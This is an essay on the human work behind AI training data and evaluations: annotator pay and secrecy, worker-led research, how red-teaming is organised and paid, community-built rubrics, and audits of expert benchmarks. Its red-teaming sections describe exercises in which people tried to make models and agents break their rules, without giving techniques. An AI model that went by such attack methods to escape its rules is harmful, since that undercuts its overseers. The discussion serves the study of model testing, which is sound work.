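Most of the workers knew little English, but two platforms gave instructions only in English and the third used faulty automatic translations. So workers wrote each other guides in Spanish that explained the categories and how to avoid a ban. They also warned each other about tasks in which a software fault marked correct answers as wrong. The guides probably prevented many mistakes, but raters who seem to agree independently may have picked up the same error from the same guide.

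Payment rules can also discourage workers from reporting bad data. One set of instructions for labelling a vehicle's surroundings said that scenes with shifting sensor readings were useless to the customer and that workers would not be paid for labelling them. It told workers to check for the problem before starting. Someone who notices it only after half an hour of labelling has a reason to submit the scene and hope it passes. Miceli and Posada do not report how often that happened.

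Both studies document whose interpretation a label records, but neither compared the labels with an independent standard. Following the client's definition can make labels more valid if that definition suits the purpose. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, needs every annotator to label a police car in the same way. Following a client's definition of hate speech also makes labels consistent, but the people the speech targets may not accept that those labels measure hate.

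### Data workers as the researchers

In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls that after years of studying data workers, she had built a career on their stories without improving their conditions. She and her colleagues set up the Data Workers' Inquiry, which pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 workers from ten countries produced 21 reports, comics, podcasts, films and other works between 2023 and 2025.

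Workers, alone or in groups, chose a question, a method and a format for the results. They managed their own budgets, which could cover payments to the colleagues they interviewed, and they owned what they produced. The organisers provided training and advisers, and local lawyers checked each work before publication. A trauma therapist joined the project only after some workers had found the interviews retraumatising, and Miceli wishes she had brought one in earlier.

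The organisers paid workers €35 an hour, roughly what a German university pays an entry-level researcher, for 50 to 70 hours of work. Each worker received between €1,750 and €2,450, regardless of what they found. The platform workers in Venezuela had earned less than €35 in an average week. The pay seems fair for research, but workers who hope for more such work may be reluctant to disappoint the organisers.

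This is much more power than participants in most studies have, but the organisers still decided who could join. They required some involvement in organising workers, and preferred people who knew how to handle the risk of retaliation. The requirement helped protect the workers, but it also selected people likely to have grievances. The organisers, whose method draws on Karl Marx's 1880 questionnaire for French workers, say they were uncomfortable when they learned that one worker-researcher favoured neoliberal economics. They also admit that editing a worker's account could change its meaning.

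Many of the studies are about working conditions. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former content moderator in Nairobi, interviewed migrant women about gender-based violence and their dependence on work visas. A Syrian refugee in Lebanon interviewed her labelling team for the Data Workers' Inquiry and describes irregular work and income.

Miceli says that two of the works show a link between working conditions and the quality of training data. One is *Annotate to Educate* (2024), a short film by Yasser Alrayes, a Syrian engineering student, about how annotators are trained. Alrayes explains that every labelling project has its own rules and that the training leaves some of them out. Annotators discover the missing rules by making mistakes, and by the time they know them all, the project is often over. One colleague expected to work five hours but spent another five correcting that work. Another colleague's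 pay depended on her speed and error rate, and changed at the end of each project.

These accounts are good evidence that poor training wastes annotators' time, but weaker evidence about its effect on the finished data, because the annotators were correcting their mistakes before the work reached the client. A company could test whether better training improves the labels by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its teams and having an outsider check a sample of every team's finished work.

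### Pay, secrecy and the loss of work

Recent surveys cover many more workers but provide less information about the work they produce. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) compares 220 data workers in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela. It finds widespread hardship and informal work among highly educated people. A developer therefore can't assume that low-paid annotators lack ability. But the survey concerns the workers' circumstances, and a well-educated person may still label carelessly if paid for only a few seconds of thought.

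*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) uses a December 2025 survey of Kenyan data workers. The researchers looked for links between pay, hours, experience, employment type and exposure to graphic content, but not between any of these and label accuracy. They recruited through the messaging channel of a workers' collective and did not pay respondents. People who join a collective may have worse jobs or be more willing to complain than other data workers, and those who work the longest hours may have had no time to answer.

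Workers can improve such surveys by helping to write them. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), the African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO, a data-rights organisation, worked together for seven months and agreed how to divide the budget. They adjusted the questionnaire's wage brackets to local salaries. If the lowest bracket had been "under $1,000 a month", nearly everyone might have ticked it, and the results could not have distinguished low wages from very low ones. Participation improved the measurement of pay in this study, but not of the workers' labels.

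Secrecy can prevent workers from understanding or discussing what they are labelling. One client of the Buenos Aires company wanted pictures of genuine and altered identity documents, so the company asked workers to photograph their own and their relatives' documents. A manager had to persuade them that this was safe but could say little about the client's plans because the company had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Global Voices' *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025) describes a displaced Syrian annotator who thought the buildings and vehicles in her satellite images looked familiar. Like the Havasupai, these workers had little say in what others did with the material they supplied. Secrecy can also reduce accuracy, since an annotator who doesn't know the purpose of a label can't tell which mistakes would be serious.

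Workers who speak publicly can lose their jobs. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that content moderators in Turkey accused a TikTok contractor of firing them for trying to form a union. Three moderators of Facebook and Instagram in Germany used false names and distorted voices for their Data Workers' Inquiry podcast. They also recorded it in German, because their accents in English might have identified them. Workers who fear retaliation may not tell a manager that an instruction is wrong, though none of these reports measures how often they stay silent.

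Fear of retaliation may also affect the research. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang chose companies that recruit from vulnerable groups partly because these responded most openly to requests for access. In Sofia, the company's founder proposed whom to interview, and another informant sometimes translated. A worker might well hesitate to criticise the company in front of a colleague. On the Venezuelan platforms, the researchers instead recruited through workers' online groups, so they missed people who belonged to none. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) also followed workers' online groups, and it used a survey and small focus groups. Four of the focus groups, with ten people in all, discussed pay.

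Developers publish little that would fill these gaps. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a 2022 Anthropic project selected the most prolific US-based crowdworkers and did not filter them by agreement. This avoided penalising dissent but may have favoured fast workers. For Claude 3, Anthropic said only that several platforms engaged and managed its data workers, whose tasks included choosing between outputs and testing for vulnerabilities.

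Bad working conditions alone don't show that the data is bad. An underpaid annotator may work carefully out of pride or fear, and controlled experiments have found that higher pay increases the amount of work people do more than its accuracy. The field studies provide stronger evidence that particular rules harm the data, such as punishing workers for disagreeing with a client when they have no way to send that client their objections.

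### Who tests the models for failures

Red-teamers have more freedom than most annotators because their task is to find failures that the developer hasn't anticipated. What they find depends on who they are and what they know. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways of organising the work. The essay draws on related research rather than fieldwork with red teams, which companies rarely let outsiders observe.

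Employees who red-team their company's models have secure jobs and usually understand the technology, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment or discuss their findings publicly. They may also overlook harms that don't affect people like them, as the engineers who first moderated social media often did. Developers can invite outside experts, but the developers choose which fields those experts come from. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, mainly in cybersecurity and in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online services. Instead of money, companies may offer such experts free use of a model, a better reputation or job opportunities.

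Contractors can supply many more people. In an early Anthropic project, several hundred untrained crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot behave badly and then judged whether its answers were harmful. This is quick, but a person who doesn't recognise a harm won't look for it or record it.

STAR, a method that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, directs the testing more closely. Each red-teamer's instructions include which rule to try to make the model break and, for some tasks, which demographic group the harmful content should concern. People inside and outside that group then judge the conversation, and another rater considers serious disagreements. Weidinger and colleagues reported that STAR covered possible failures more broadly and that raters from the targeted group were more likely to say the model had broken a rule.

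STAR is an early test of two ideas that also appear in participatory research: deliberately covering neglected subjects, and asking the people concerned. The matched raters reported violations at a higher rate, which suggests that outsiders miss some harms. It could also mean that the matched raters apply a stricter standard, and there is no independent test to settle which. The developer still chose the rules and the groups, so STAR gives affected people a say in the ratings but little control over what it tests for.

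Public red-teaming events can include people whom a company might never hire. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tested large language models from several companies. They included security consultants and doctoral students, and the organisers removed enough technical barriers for novices and children to take part. Participants had 50 minutes each and earned points for completing challenges. The event showed that a large and varied group can do this work. However, people who attend a hacker conference don't represent the general public, and short sessions are better suited to finding failures that appear quickly.

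Later exercises had narrower aims. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in English and in their own languages. Their knowledge of local stereotypes qualified them for the job. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own marginalisation can easily become transactional, giving the company a list of failures and the participants little in return. Compensation can partly address this, but participants would need some power over what happens next to know whether the company fixed anything.

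### What payment per successful attack rewards

Paying for each success encourages effort, but also encourages people to repeat whatever already works. Suppose a red-teamer earns $5 for every harmful answer she obtains. A familiar approach takes five minutes and works 60 percent of the time, so she can expect to earn $36 an hour. Exploring a new kind of harm takes 20 minutes per attempt and works 5 percent of the time, so she can expect to earn 75 cents an hour. She will stick to the familiar approach, and the developer will pay for many examples of the same failure without learning about the new kind of harm.

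A red-teamer's success rate is hard to interpret. If a model fails in 60 percent of her attempts, that doesn't mean it is dangerous in 60 percent of ordinary conversations, or that it is worse than a model that failed in 20 percent of someone else's attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. This is ample evidence that the agents could fail, but the success rate depends on how often participants repeated themselves and which targets they chose.

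A developer could pay only for the first report of each distinct failure. That rewards exploration, but if two people find the same problem an hour apart, the second earns nothing for it. Somebody also has to decide which failures count as distinct. If the developer decides alone, it can save money and avoid embarrassment by classing a new problem as an old one. Red-teamers who judge their own success have the opposite incentive, because they earn more if they count an old problem as new.

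*To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at DEF CON in 2024 in which 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants could earn a bounty by showing that the public documentation needed more information about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. A single bad answer is weak evidence for such a claim, so the rule gave them a reason to look for patterns. However, the panel that judged the claims came from OLMo's own safety programme, so the developer still decided which findings to accept.

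Paying people by the hour to test assigned subjects avoids the incentive to repeat easy successes and makes failed attempts worth recording, but some people may make little effort. None of these exercises randomly assigned people to different pay rules, so nobody knows how large either effect is.

### Distress among red-teamers

Red-teamers read disturbing material, as content moderators do, but they also help to create it, sometimes by playing the part of an abuser or a racist. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own risks to mental health. They cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

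Much of the argument rests on comparisons with other work. In a survey of 188 content moderators, for example, those who saw distressing content more often also reported more distress. The closest comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and the reaction was weaker but still present when they communicated with her only by text. The experiment supports the idea that harming a fictional person can be upsetting, but not that it causes lasting illness. Soldiers who have killed people are a much more distant comparison.

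Anthropic measured the well-being of its own red-teamers and found that they felt positively about the work. This is consistent with the interviews, because tasks vary in how disturbing they are, people who find the work unbearable may leave before anyone surveys them, and interview studies about distress may attract red-teamers who have experienced it. These sources are not enough to calculate what share of red-teamers suffer harm.

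Pendse and colleagues look for remedies in other professions with similar demands, including acting, therapy and conflict photography. OpenAI also recommends mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent in its account of its external red-teaming. The case for such support doesn't depend on better test results, and no study has yet tested whether it produces them. It plausibly could, because a distressed red-teamer may avoid the worst subjects or stop after one attempt, and the report will then list few failures in those areas. If people can decline a subject without losing pay, and the developer records that they declined it, a reader can at least tell when a subject has few reported failures because it wasn't tested.

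## Evaluations built with communities

The developer usually chooses which topics red-teamers test. In a few recent projects, people outside the developer helped decide what a test covers or what counts as a good answer. None of these projects gave them a veto, and only some checked whether the results were more accurate.

### Rubrics for pictures of cultural objects

Image generators often get unfamiliar objects wrong. A model asked for a guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, may draw a walking stick. Johnson and colleagues wanted people who know such objects well to define an acceptable picture, so they worked with 10 blind and low-vision people in Britain, and with nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two states in southern India.

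Research team members from each community chose two objects for its group to discuss. The British group discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Tamil Nadu group discussed a board game called Pallanguzhi and a drum called the Mridangam. The Kerala group discussed the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

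In hour-long online workshops, participants reviewed a mixture of AI-generated images and real photographs, with spoken descriptions for those who couldn't see them. They decided whether each picture could represent the object to the general public, then listed the criteria that mattered most. The researchers paid £75 in Britain and 500 rupees (about £4.50) in India, a gap too large to be explained by lower prices in India alone.

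The researchers then turned the comments into yes-or-no criteria, grouped by the reasons participants had given. The rubric for the guide cane has seven criteria under two headings:

- **A blind person could use it.** The cane isn't deformed, has no curved handle, is shaped like a stick about five feet long, has white sections and has a tip at the bottom.
- **Nobody would mistake it for something else.** It isn't a wooden walking stick and has no decorative stripes like a candy cane.

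A picture passes only if it meets all seven. The rubric includes the second heading because walking sticks are mainly for sighted people, and participants were disappointed by pictures that confused them with the canes blind people use. Participants disagreed about whether a cane with red reflective tape was acceptable, so the researchers left tape out of the rubric. This keeps the rubric simple, but a picture with red tape can pass even if some blind people strongly object to it. The researchers made this decision themselves, and they describe the participants' role as consultation.

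For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write rubrics for the same objects. It did well on the saree. But its rubric for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which a blind person can't use, and its rubric for the Mridangam left out the black circular membrane that gives the instrument its tone. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

Other criteria were preferences, which knowledge alone would not have supplied. Braille notetakers commonly have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one. Participants wanted pictures of these devices to show the braille keyboard, because it reflects a culture of touch and supports their case for public investment in accessible technology.

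### When a model applies the rubric

Johnson and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could apply the community's rubrics. They generated 50 new pictures of each object with five image models. The researcher who had run the workshops for an object checked its pictures by hand, and GPT-4o checked the same pictures. The two agreed on 78 to 88 percent of them. That sounds good, but most of the pictures were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would also have scored well. The last column shows how often such a judge would have agreed with the researcher:

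| Object | Pictures the researcher accepted | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The guide cane was the only object for which GPT-4o clearly matched the researcher's judgments better than rejecting every picture would have. It accepted about 10 of the 50 notetaker pictures, seven or eight of which the researcher had rejected. For Pallanguzhi, it accepted only about two of the nine pictures that the researcher had accepted. These figures don't support replacing the human judge for most of the objects, even though rejecting every picture would be useless for comparing image models, since they would all score zero.

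GPT-4o was much better at judging some criteria than others. It agreed with the researcher 98 percent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 percent of the time on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern and 43 percent on the shape of the boat's stern. Many of the criteria it judged badly were very important to participants. Automated scoring can therefore lose much of what the workshops added.

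Requiring a picture to meet every criterion makes this worse. If a judge is right 90 percent of the time on each of seven criteria and its errors are independent, it will pass a picture that meets all seven only 48 percent of the time. A developer could reduce the problem by using the model to check the easy criteria and paying people to check the rest.

### Samiksha: health questions in three Indian languages

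In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) gave community members more of the work. Their benchmark, Samiksha, tests how well chatbots answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India ran the project in the summer of 2025. Karya provides paid data work to people with few opportunities.

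The researchers began by interviewing representatives of five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. They grouped what they heard into eight topics, such as maternal health and caring for older relatives, and added a ninth for everything else. They didn't pay the organisations but plan to as the project grows.

Karya then recruited 15 data workers, five for each language, and paid them 10 rupees (about 11 US cents) for each question they wrote. They wrote 810 questions, an average of 54 each, which earned a worker about 540 rupees. Many of the questions involve family pressure or local beliefs as well as medicine. One worker asked whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women at home want a baby breastfed straight after birth but hospital doctors prevent it.

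The workers' questions still partly reflected the researchers' examples. After seeing a sample question about snakebite, several workers wrote about rat bites. The invented questions also tended to be less urgent than the problems people bring to a chatbot. Workers had adapted 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs into each language, but the researchers left these out of the evaluation because many made little sense outside the original conversation. So the test covers questions 15 people thought they might ask, which may differ from patients' actual questions.

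In the last stage, 23 workers rated answers from three models for 20 rupees per task. Twelve of them had also written questions. They judged whether each answer was clear, helpful, accurate and complete, and chose which of two answers they preferred. They recorded a spoken explanation for each judgement. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model and one of the three being tested, rated the same answers.

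The correlation between the workers' scores and either model's was only about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two models' scores. The models gave nearly everything high marks. In the head-to-head comparisons, every judge put Llama 3.1 last, but the workers and Sarvam-M preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M therefore showed no sign of favouring its own answers. A developer could choose a different chatbot depending on which judge they relied on.

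Part of the low correlation could be noise. If a second round of ratings by workers would correlate 0.25 with the first, and a second round by the model would correlate 0.81, then even two judges with identical underlying standards would reach a correlation of only

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.81} = 0.45$$

The observed 0.13 is well below that, so noise of this size could hide a moderate relationship but not a close one.

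Neither set of scores is clearly right. Hamna and colleagues conclude that workers penalised subtle factual errors that the models overlooked, but the workers themselves found accuracy hard to judge. The researchers deliberately wrote no reference answers, because they thought open questions have no single correct reply and good references would need a lot of expert time. That is reasonable for a question about dividing care between relatives, but less so for a medical question, such as whether papaya leaves help with dengue, which one worker asked.

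### How much power the workers had

Samiksha's workers had more freedom than most annotators. They wrote their own questions, could skip topics they disliked, and compared answers without the client defining "better". Their pay didn't depend on agreeing with anyone. During training, coordinators told them that they were evaluating the chatbots and were not being evaluated themselves, which made them more willing to criticise.

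The workers had little say in anything else. The researchers chose the models, the criteria and the pay, and Karya's coordinators reviewed each question and sent some back for revision. Because workers were paid by the question, they also had no financial reason to spend longer on a realistic one.

The civil-society organisations had more influence over the content, but much of their advice did not become criteria. They wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, to reassure people without giving orders, and to consider the user's family and social situation. The researchers condensed this into clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, partly because each test was a single question and answer. A chatbot that asks a sensible question before giving advice might lose marks for being incomplete. The four criteria would suit almost any chatbot test, so most of the community's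 contribution to Samiksha is in its questions.

### Public input to the rules for models

Other projects have asked people for general rules instead of test questions. In STELA, which Stevie Bergman and colleagues published in 2024, focus groups of people from underrepresented communities in the United States deliberated about how chatbots should behave. Hamna and colleagues cite it as an earlier community-centred method. Group members can hear an objection and change their minds, which they can't do when rating answers alone. Deliberation might have helped with the red tape on the guide cane, and Johnson and colleagues suggest it for criteria on which people disagree. But a group can reach consensus because quieter members give way, so it helps to record objections along with the final rule.

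In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had 500 Americans try a method for combining people's values, using three deliberately divisive prompts. Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt that the process had represented them well. This is evidence about whether people would accept such a process, but satisfied participants can't tell whether a model trained on the results would behave as they intended.

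The public has since had some influence on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company consulted roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. Participants also scored ready-made criteria and could write their own, but they did not read the Model Spec itself. OpenAI did not announce what it paid them.

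A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80 percent may overstate people's support for the document. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so its rankings might have matched participants' preferences even without the Model Spec. Repeating the ranking without the document would show how much this matters.

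OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns and kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. In one conversation, the model had missed a hint of suicide, and the researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to notice it.

Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. One reason for OpenAI to keep the decision was that participants ranked answers to individual prompts, while reviewers also considered whether a permissive rule might allow political manipulation on a large scale. Still, the public could influence the rules only where OpenAI agreed.

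### Did participation make the tests more valid?

The best evidence for building evaluations with communities is that participants found content others had missed, such as the Mridangam's membrane. Zahra and colleagues go further, treating the participation of affected communities as a requirement for validity. Their audit of SimpleQA shows why counting the countries a benchmark covers is not enough. Nearly a third of its 362 questions about the Global South come from one contributor who kept asking about Colombian municipalities.

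They also collected 50 alternative questions, on subjects such as oral traditions and community knowledge. On their scale of cultural shortcomings, where lower is better, the questions averaged 0.64, compared with 1.78 for SimpleQA. But they chose these questions to show that the scale gives good questions low scores, so the result isn't evidence that participation produces better tests.

New content in an evaluation changes the ranking of models only if the models perform differently on it. In the drum pictures, every image from DALL·E 3, Flux and Stable Diffusion lacked the membrane, while GPT Image-1 mostly failed by adding unusual decoration. A rubric that did not check for the membrane would have missed this difference. Johnson and colleagues compared the content of the two kinds of rubric but did not score the same pictures with both, so the effect on scores is unknown. Samiksha's rankings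 changed when a different judge applied the criteria, but this is not evidence about who should write the criteria. To test that, the same workers could rate the same models on Samiksha's questions and on a standard health test translated into their languages.

Agreement with an outside criterion would be stronger evidence. Johnson and colleagues found that their rubrics matched the majority view of workshop participants for more than 80 percent of the pictures. But they had written the rubrics from those participants' comments on the same pictures, a limitation they acknowledge. A fair test would compare the rubrics with new people's judgments of new pictures.

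In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at OpenAI. They built a rubric for each prompt from the criteria that the 1,000 people had written and rated. They then had 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants, new and returning alike, preferred the answer with the higher rubric score in a little over 60 percent of comparisons. The rubrics matched the combined ranking of all participants in about 75 percent of comparisons.

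These two figures fit together. Suppose that 70 percent of people share the majority's preference in a typical comparison. A rubric that picks the majority's favourite three times out of four will match an individual's choice with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

So the rubrics predict the average view fairly well, and individuals less well because they disagree with each other.

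This shows that the criteria captured something that holds beyond the original answers and people. The test still measures preferences, so it can't show that the preferred answers were true or safe. To find out whether public involvement explains the result, researchers would need to run the same test on rubrics that OpenAI's staff or a model wrote without public input.

The person affected can sometimes supply a better criterion than popularity. For devices that speak for people who can't rely on their own voices, *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking the user what she meant to convey, asking the listener what he understood, and measuring the gap against standards the user sets. If she meant to joke and he heard an insult, the device failed, however natural its voice sounded. The proposal has not yet produced results, but it lets the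 user define success and still gives evaluators something to check.

### Who speaks for a community, and at what cost

A workshop of eight people is enough to discover a missing criterion, but not to establish what a community wants. Even if eight randomly chosen people all agree, up to about 31 percent of their community could plausibly disagree. Johnson and colleagues recruited through their own networks, which gives weaker evidence than a random sample, and they treat participants as experts on their own experience rather than as representatives. Participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures, which suggests this caution is right.

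Samiksha's question writers were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. They could write about caring for an ageing father, but none was old enough to write from the father's perspective. The civil-society organisations could fill some of these gaps, though their representatives warned that their views could not replace those of users. The representatives also disagreed with each other. One accepted a reassuring answer that was slightly too optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

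A larger sample doesn't remove the problem. Participants in OpenAI's project had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include Islamic context, and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version of the rubrics keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt, and it includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the group. They also published the full set of criteria, so other researchers can at least see what was left out.

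Teleki and colleagues point to projects that communities run themselves, such as Te Hiku Media's speech recognition, built by and for Māori people. Owning a project lets a community refuse a use it dislikes, which no participant in the company-led projects could do, but it doesn't settle who within the community makes that decision.

The payments were small. Johnson and colleagues' 27 participants received about £830 in total, and Samiksha's 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, or less than $100. Most of the expense must have been staff time spent running workshops, training workers and analysing comments. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that repeating this for thousands of communities would be impractical.

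They suggest having community members check a rubric drafted by a model, and running full workshops only where the draft is poor. This would save much time, but people are better at correcting what a draft says than at noticing what it leaves out. A blind reviewer would probably object to a rubric that mentioned a visual display on a braille notetaker. But a drummer might approve a sensible list of criteria without noticing that it omits the membrane. Similarly, women with arthritis ranked a list of symptoms that didn't include fatigue.

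## Audits of tests written by domain experts

Samiksha's data workers found it hard to judge whether medical answers were accurate. Physicians should do better, and developers now pay physicians, scientists and programmers to write test questions, supply the answers or grade models' responses. Audits of these tests have found clear mistakes that a second expert can often catch, as well as disagreements between competent people that checking does not settle. Audits are less likely to find what the experts never thought to include, because auditors mostly check the existing questions.

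### What different pay rules reward

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other specialists in the same field tried each question, and so did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. Writers earned bonuses when the specialists got a question right and the outsiders got it wrong, and the people answering earned bonuses for accuracy. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the pay at about $95 an hour.

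This rule rewards questions that are hard but answerable. A writer whose answer key is wrong will usually lose the bonus, because an independent specialist is unlikely to pick the same wrong answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, specialists matched the key 65 percent of the time and outsiders 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The specialists' figure rises to 74 percent if the mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards are discounted. The remaining quarter includes both faulty questions and mistakes that nobody recognised.

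Some errors probably remain even in GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the hardest questions. LabIndex, a website that summarises benchmarks, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8 percent may be invalid, which would be about 16 questions. The model GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3 percent, so it misses about seven. If the estimate is right, it gives the expected answer to at least nine invalid questions, perhaps because it infers what the writer meant or because the answers were in its training data.

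*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered question writers a $500,000 prize pool. People reviewed a question only after several leading models had answered it incorrectly. This setup rewards writers for finding gaps in what models know, but a question with a wrong answer key can also pass the filter, because the models' correct answers are marked wrong.

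Jin and colleagues also blame how reviewers are paid. A reviewer on a flat fee earns as much for a careless approval as for an hour of checking. For KINA, their own test, two reviewers assess each question separately, and the one with the higher score gets a bonus if that score clears a minimum. They prove that a reviewer gains by working carefully if the bonus exceeds the extra cost of careful work divided by the smallest increase that work brings in the chance of winning. If careful work takes an extra $20 worth of a reviewer's time and raises that chance by at least 25 percentage points, a bonus above $80 is enough.

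The proof assumes that better reviews get higher scores. But KINA's procedure appears to calculate a reviewer's score from the marks they give the question, in which case the more generous reviewer gets the higher score. Randomly auditing 5 to 10 percent of approved questions, and penalizing both reviewers if a question is flawed, should limit this problem.

### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

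Phan and colleagues logged about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 defeated the models. Suppose that 5 percent of the 70,000, or 3,500, had a wrong answer in the key, and that the models never gave the same wrong answer. All 3,500 would pass the filter, along with 9,500 sound questions. The error rate would rise from 5 to 27 percent without anyone making another mistake. In general, if a share $e$ of questions has a wrong key and the models fail a share $f$ of the sound ones, the error rate after filtering is

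$$\frac{e}{e + (1 - e)f}$$

Better models make the problem worse. If they had failed only 3 percent of the sound questions, about 2,000 of those would have passed alongside the 3,500 wrong ones, and 64 percent of the surviving questions would be wrong. A starting rate of 5 percent isn't far-fetched. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.5 percent for MMLU, an older test that didn't use such a filter. (KINA does use one. At least three of five leading models must fail each question.)

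Human review can remove wrong answers after the filter, but the exam's reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than about five minutes. GPQA's approach suggests a stronger safeguard, which is to also require two specialists to match the answer key independently. Suppose each specialist matches the key on 65 percent of sound questions and 10 percent of questions with wrong answers. About 4,000 of the 9,500 sound questions would survive, along with 35 of the 3,500 with wrong answers, so less than 1 percent of the remaining questions would have wrong answers. The developer would lose more than half of the sound questions, probably including many of the hardest. If specialists in a field share a misconception, more wrong answers would get through.

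### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, rechecked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using experts and its own software, it found that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* treats all of these answers as incorrect or misleading, although published papers can also be wrong.

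The organisers then ran their own checks. Phan and colleagues now report that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the exam's answers. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, the figure is 18 or 25 percent, depending on how they count the experts' verdicts. If 15 percent of the answers are wrong, a model that knows every right answer will score only about 85 percent.

The organisers also paid people to report faulty questions, and the exam has shrunk to 2,500 questions from the 3,000 that Scale AI announced at its first release. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and still found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

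Some audits count other faults as well as wrong answers. Jin and colleagues report that only 26 percent of the questions in a later audit passed without changes, but some of the other 74 percent may have had correct answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the exam, separates faults in the question, the answer and the written solution. An unnecessary step in a solution is a fault, but it does not affect a model's score if the final answer is right.

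### Software tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. Each model gets the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its fix. The software's developers wrote those tests, usually to check one particular fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

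OpenAI later re-examined 138 of the 500, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a working program that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

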